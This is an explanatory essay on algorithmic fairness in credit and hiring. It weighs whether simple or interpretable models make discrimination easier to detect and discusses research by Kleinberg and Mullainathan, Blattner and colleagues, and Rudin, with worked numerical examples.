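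Economists have proposed formal tests for this question. In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) test whether an algorithm can be made fairer without giving up accuracy or another stated goal. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) tests the null hypothesis that no less discriminatory alternative exists, so a lender with little data will usually pass because the test has little power. Lenders also lack repayment data on refused applicants, which makes an alternative's accuracy harder to measure.

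Even a proven alternative may not help the person who brings the case. Suppose Chloe and Dev are in group B and the other three are in group A. Refit 2 approves Dev as well as Ana and Ben, which narrows the gap between the groups, but it still refuses Chloe.

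## Do simpler models make discrimination easier to detect?

Many of the problems described so far come from models that nobody can interpret, so a regulator might try to avoid these problems by requiring lenders and employers to use simple models. The argument for this is that an analyst can detect discrimination by testing the coefficients of a simple model, such as a logistic regression, which has one for each characteristic. Boosted trees and neural networks have no such coefficients, so an institution that switches to one gains accuracy but makes its decisions harder to challenge. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, describe the idea that interpretable models are easier to check for bias as a common theme in the research.

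People can read a short formula, which helps in some disputes, but a lender's model usually doesn't include the coefficient that would reveal discrimination.

### Whose coefficient?

The auditor's coefficient of 0.82 on group B came from her own regression of refusals, since the lender's formula could not include group membership. She can run the same regression on refusals from a neural network. In either case she needs the right controls in the right mathematical form, and a simple lending model doesn't guarantee she will have them.

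Suppose a lender gives an applicant one point for high debts and one for late payments, and refuses anyone with two points. In both groups, half of the applicants have high debts and half have late payments. In group A the two are unrelated, so 25% of applicants have both. In group B they tend to go together, and 40% have both. An auditor fits a linear regression of refusals on high debts, late payments and group membership. It estimates that group B's refusal rate is 15 percentage points higher than group A's, although the lender treats applicants with identical files the same. If she adds a term for having both problems, the coefficient on group B drops to zero.

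The lender's rule is very simple, but the error still arises because the cut-off makes the effect of late payments depend on debts. Nearly every lending rule has a cut-off. Double machine learning avoids the error if its learner can find this interaction, and it works the same way whether the lender used this rule or a model with a thousand trees.

### What the lender's own coefficients show

Testing the lender's own coefficients, such as the 0.5 for each late payment, matters only if someone wants to know whether late payments predict default among borrowers in general. For a short formula, the textbook p-value is often unreliable for this purpose because an algorithm has usually chosen which variables to keep.

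Even a regression with few variables can be hard to interpret. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) reports a linear regression of default on eight variables, using the credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card. One variable indicates that the balance on the person's newest premium card is missing, and another indicates that the credit limit on that card is missing. Each has a correlation of 0.26 with default, since the two are missing for almost the same people, but their coefficients are 9.50 and −9.49. An analyst who looked at only one coefficient would conclude that a missing entry has a very large effect on risk, but the two effects nearly cancel when both entries are missing.

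Sensible coefficients also don't rule out a large gap between groups. The lender that scored people only by neighbourhood had a model that was correct on average for both groups, but the lender refused 70% of the good borrowers in group B compared with 13% in group A.

Simple models do have one clear advantage here, because when a formula just adds up contributions, the gap between two groups' average scores splits exactly into a part for each characteristic. Suppose that, on average, members of group B have a ratio of debt to income 0.05 higher than members of group A, 0.2 more late payments and incomes $10,000 lower. Under the lender's formula, debts add 0.15 to the gap in scores, late payments add 0.10 and income adds 0.10. A plaintiff who has to name the policy that caused a disparity could point to the weight on late payments and say how much of the gap it accounts for.

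When characteristics interact, the gap no longer splits between them in a unique way. In the earlier example, a late payment adds 10 points to the default risk of someone with low debts and 22 points to that of someone with high debts. How much of the gap comes from late payments depends on which characteristic the analyst changes first. Shapley values give a single answer, but it is based on a convention that the other side can dispute.

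### Can a court examine the process?

The paper that presents the Boston mortgage simulation gives the strongest legal argument that complexity makes it harder to identify the practice that caused a disparity. In a series of cases from around 2008, plaintiffs argued that Black and Hispanic borrowers had paid higher interest and fees than the lenders' base rates could explain. Nobody could observe why individual brokers had charged what they did, so the courts examined the lenders' policy of letting brokers set the final price.

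Replacing a broker with an algorithm should make the process easier to examine, because people can inspect the algorithm's rule. But if the rule combines dozens of overlapping characteristics, each with a small weight, discrimination may not be traceable to any single one. The researchers conclude that the law should rely less on finding the responsible variable and more on examining the prices that a rule produces for a chosen population, as their stress test does.

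Their evidence suggests a narrower problem than complexity. The lists of variables that changed from sample to sample came from lasso regressions, which are among the most readable models a lender could use. Requiring readable models would therefore not make the lists stable, unless lenders also had to discard most of the variables in the file.

Even if the focus moved to outcomes, the two sides would still argue about which borrowers are comparable because, as the researchers note, courts have given little guidance on that or on which statistical test to use.

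Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, compare rules by when they apply. A requirement to use simple models applies before training, so the regulator has to set it without knowing what the data will show. Penalties for bad outcomes apply after deployment, and they can punish a lender for a recession or an unusual set of applicants. A regulator can also test a trained model before anyone uses it. This is rarely possible with human decisions because no one has a complete description of what a loan officer will do.

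Gillis and colleagues think testing at this stage has the most promise, but they acknowledge it can be expensive, because the regulator may need the training data and the skill to evaluate a complicated model. A regulator with a small budget could wait for a disparity to appear and only then examine how the lender built the model.

### Merging people into coarse categories

Requiring simple models can also affect the groups that the requirement is meant to protect. Kleinberg and Mullainathan study models that simplify by putting different people in the same category and giving them all the category's average score. Each category fixes some characteristics and ignores the rest, such as "strong grades, any essay". Dropping variables or using a short decision tree produces categories like these.

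They assume that a person's true qualification depends only on the recorded characteristics, not on group membership. They also assume that one group is disadvantaged, meaning that the better a profile is, the higher the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people who have it.

The following numbers fit an example in the paper. A college has 1,000 applicants, half from an advantaged group A and half from a disadvantaged group B. Only applicants with both strong grades and a strong essay succeed, though in the paper the others have a very small chance.

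| Grades | Essay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 360 | 10 |
| Strong | Weak | 90 | 40 |
| Weak | Strong | 40 | 90 |
| Weak | Weak | 10 | 360 |

The college has 250 places. To keep its process simple, it stops reading essays and fills the places at random from the 500 applicants with strong grades. On average, 185 of those admitted succeed and 25 come from group B.

The first theorem is that for every simple rule of this kind, there is another rule that is at least as good at every admission rate, both in the average quality of the people admitted and in the disadvantaged group's share of places, and strictly better on both at some rate. Here the college could first admit the ten people in group B with strong grades and strong essays, then fill the other 240 places at random from the remaining applicants with strong grades. Of the 250 admitted, about 186 would succeed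 and about 30 would come from group B.

| Rule for 250 places | Expected successes | Expected places for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong grades only | 185 | 25 |
| Strong grades, with group B's strong essays first | 186 | 30 |
| Strong grades and strong essays | 250 | 7 |
| Strong grades, group A first | 200 | 0 |

The improvement is small, and it comes from a rule under which essays are read only for group B. If the groups are racial, that would be disparate treatment in many settings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the disadvantage could instead be geographic, which colleges are often allowed to consider, and that lawmakers need to know what they give up by banning the use of group membership.

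A college that can't use group membership has to choose between the first rule and the third. The simple rule gives group B 25 places instead of 7, which fits the intuition that simple rules are fairer. But the group's strongest members, the ten applicants who are strong on both, have a 50% chance of a place when the college ignores essays and a 68% chance when it reads them.

The second theorem matters more for detection. When the college reads both grades and essays, knowing an applicant's group doesn't help it predict success. Once it stops reading essays, group membership does help, because 80% of group A's applicants with strong grades would succeed, compared with 20% of group B's. A college that cared only about success would then want to put group A first, as in the last row of the table. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that any group-blind simplification that merges people with different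 qualifications creates this incentive.

They connect it to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew significantly after the laws took effect. One explanation is that employers without the records used race as a stand-in for them.

The theorems cover only simple models that put people into categories and score each category by its average. A logistic regression on fifty characteristics generally does neither, so the theorems don't show that it creates the same inequity. They apply best to short decision trees, and to lenders or employers who discard informative variables to make a model easier to explain.

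### Regulating a model through a summary

Blattner and colleagues ask whether a regulator should require a simple model or allow a complex one and control it through a simple description. In their setup, a lender wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator also cares about accuracy, but has another goal too, such as a smaller gap in scores between groups. She can't examine the lender's whole model, because it is too complicated or the lender keeps it secret. She sees only a linear regression of the model's scores on a few chosen variables, which Blattner and colleagues call an explainer.

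The regulator sets the coefficients that this summary must have. Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender will then follow the regulator's instructions for the part of the score that the summary captures and set the rest however it prefers.

In the example of high debts and late payments, the four kinds of applicant are equally common, and their default rates are 5% with neither problem, 15% with only one and 37% with both. Suppose the regulator wants late payments to add 4 percentage points less to the predicted risk than the data support, because they are more common in group B. For people without high debts, she therefore wants predicted risks of 5% without late payments and 11% with them. For people with high debts, she wants 15% and 33%.

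If she sees only a summary by debts, she can set the average risk at 8% for people without high debts and 24% for people with them. The lender still decides how late payments affect its predictions within each category, so it predicts 3% or 13% for people without high debts and 13% or 35% for people with them. Each prediction is 2 percentage points from what she wants. If she instead requires a formula that uses only debts, everyone gets 8% or 24%, and the predictions are 3 points off for people without high debts and 9 points off for people with them. The complex model is better for her, even though she controls only part of it.

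The comparison reverses when the disagreement is large and the summary can't capture it. In this example, the debts-only formula is better if the regulator wants to cut the weight on late payments by more than about 9 points, over half of their average effect. The general theorem is that the regulator should allow complexity if a few variables can describe her disagreement with the lender better than they can describe her ideal model.

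The regulator can do better still by choosing a summary based on late payments. She could then set the average risk at 10% for people without late payments and 22% for people with them, and the lender's predictions would match her wishes exactly. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explainer because it consists of the variables on which the two sides disagree. Most explanation software is designed to find an agnostic explainer, which consists of the variables that best reproduce the model's scores overall. When the regulator wants a smaller gap between groups, the best variables to include are the ones that predict group membership, which are not necessarily the ones that predict default.

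If the two sides disagree only about which applicants matter most, a regulator has no reason to restrict a model that has learned the correct risk for every file. The best simple formula, however, depends on who applies. If half of all applicants have late payments, the best formula based on debts alone predicts risks of 10% and 26%. In a town where only a fifth have them, the correct averages are 7% and 19%, so the formula overcharges nearly everyone there.

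### The lending test

Blattner and colleagues tried this on a sample of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They used 518 variables to predict whether each person would repay over the next two years, training boosted trees on 80% of the sample and measuring the results on the rest. The model did not use race as an input. In their setup, the lender approves anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. The summaries and the simple formulas each used five variables selected by a lasso. In the table, a positive gap favours non-minority borrowers, and the last column is calculated from the squared errors they report.

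| Model | Approval gap (points) | Gap in average score (points) | Variation in repayment explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 28% |
| Boosted trees, agnostic explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 21% |
| Boosted trees, targeted explainer | 0.0 | 4.0 | 21% |
| Five-variable formula, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 15% |
| Five-variable formula, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 12% |

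According to the paper's introduction, a very simple model reduces the approval gap by 1.0 point. In the 2023 version's results table, however, 1.0 point is the gap that remains under the regulator's preferred simple formula, and 1.8 points remain under the lender's. The simple formulas therefore removed roughly 60% to 80% of the gap. Boosted trees with a targeted explainer removed nearly all of it and predicted repayment better.

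The table also gives some reason to distrust complex models. A lender that moved from its five-variable formula to boosted trees without any oversight would have increased the approval gap from 1.8 points to 4.5. The improvement came from combining the complex model with a constraint.

The agnostic explainer used variables about past trouble with debt, such as the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted explainer relied more on how people use credit and how much they can get, including their average card limit and whether they usually pay off their balance. In a second test, the regulator worried about defaults in a recession instead of gaps between groups. The two explainers then gave similar results, because the variables that signal risk in a recession are much like those that signal risk in general.

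### What the test leaves open

The constraint closed the approval gap but left a 4-point gap in scores. If the lender used the scores to set interest rates, minority borrowers would still pay more on average. A different cut-off would probably change the approval gap.

Sampling error is a smaller concern. With about 60,000 people in the test data, a fifth of them from minorities, the standard error of an approval gap is about 0.4 points. This makes the difference between gaps of 0.0 and 0.9 points somewhat uncertain, but not the difference between 0.9 and 4.5.

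The data are a more serious limit. They show repayment only for people whom some lender had approved for one product in one year. Blattner and colleagues inferred each person's race from their name and address and combined all minorities into one group. They note that this method makes more mistakes for minorities who live in mainly white areas, and that these people tend to be better off. Nobody knows whether the models would rank the same for each minority separately.

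The regulator in the model also dislikes any gap in average scores, even one that comes entirely from differences in repayment. She doesn't check whether two people with the same risk got different decisions, so her test isn't a test for discrimination in the sense of treating comparable people differently. The constraint works by finding variables that predict minority status and adjusting their weight. The CFPB's current rule forbids lenders from deliberately using neutral criteria as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, and it is unclear how a court would view a requirement to do something similar to narrow a gap.

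The model also assumes that, apart from following the constraint, the lender aims only to predict repayment. A lender that wanted to disadvantage group B could do so through the part of the score that the summary omits. In the earlier example where device and day identify an applicant's group only in combination, a penalty for group B's pattern has no average effect for either variable, so a linear summary with those two variables would give both a coefficient of zero.

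A regulator who knows the race of the people in her test population doesn't need the summary to find such a penalty, because a stress test would reveal it. Blattner and colleagues likewise conclude that group membership is the best explainer when it is available. Their summaries of other variables are for cases where it isn't, or where the law bars the lender from using it. When the regulator knows group membership, she can measure the gap equally well whether the model is a five-variable formula or a boosted-tree model with 518 variables.

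### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that institutions should make high-stakes decisions with models that people can understand directly, instead of explaining a black box afterwards. Any explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong about some people, because one that matched it for everyone would be the same model. For example, the regulator's summary by debts gives the right averages but doesn't show how the model treats late payments. The summary may be wrong about a person who has a complaint.

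Rudin and colleagues also built a short list of rules to predict rearrest from the Florida records that researchers have used to study COMPAS. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone who reads the list can see that it uses sex, whereas outsiders would need an audit to discover this about a model that only its vendor can inspect.

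That advantage is greatest when the model uses a protected characteristic openly, and smaller when it uses a proxy. A reader of the neighbourhood rule would see that it depends on where people live, but would need data on who lives there to know how it affects group B.

Rudin's other main claim is that readable models often lose little or no accuracy on tabular data with meaningful columns. The credit card data largely support this for one kind of readable model. Blattner and colleagues compared boosted trees with an ordinary logistic regression on the 518 variables.

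| Model | Chance of ranking a random repayer above a random defaulter | Variation in repayment explained |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, 518 variables | 86.7% | 28% |
| Neural network (logistic version), 518 variables | 86.4% | 27% |
| Logistic regression, 518 variables | 86.3% | 26% |
| One commercial credit score | 84.3% | 21% |

Most of the accuracy that the five-variable formula lost therefore came from discarding 513 variables, not from adding up contributions. The gap between boosted trees and logistic regression is less than half a percentage point in the first column. The targeted constraint reduced the boosted trees' accuracy far more than switching to logistic regression would have, although switching alone would not control the gap between groups. The regulator could impose the same constraint on a logistic regression. The lending test's comparison of boosted trees with "simple"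 models is therefore weak evidence about well-built readable models that use more of the file.

A logistic regression with 518 coefficients is only partly readable. Each weight is visible and the gap in average scores splits exactly into 518 parts, but many of the variables overlap, so a plaintiff could face hundreds of pairs like the two missing-card entries. An explainable boosting machine has the same advantage and can also fit curves to the data, and its averaged version comes with confidence intervals. But it still takes a long time to read unless it has few variables.

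Rudin and others also argue that when many different models fit the data about equally well, one of them is likely to be simple. Credit files and criminal records seem to allow many such models. The lender can then choose a readable model without losing much accuracy, though it should check this on its own data. Simple models also tend to change less when the lender retrains them, as they did in Miller and Blume's simulations.

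The evidence from credit may not carry over to hiring. Each column of a credit file summarises years of behaviour in a form that predicts repayment, so a weighted sum works well. When an employer scores the text of a résumé or how applicants play online games, no single measurement means much to a reader. A short formula based on such measurements could lose more accuracy than a credit formula does, and its coefficients would give a rejected applicant little basis for challenging the decision.
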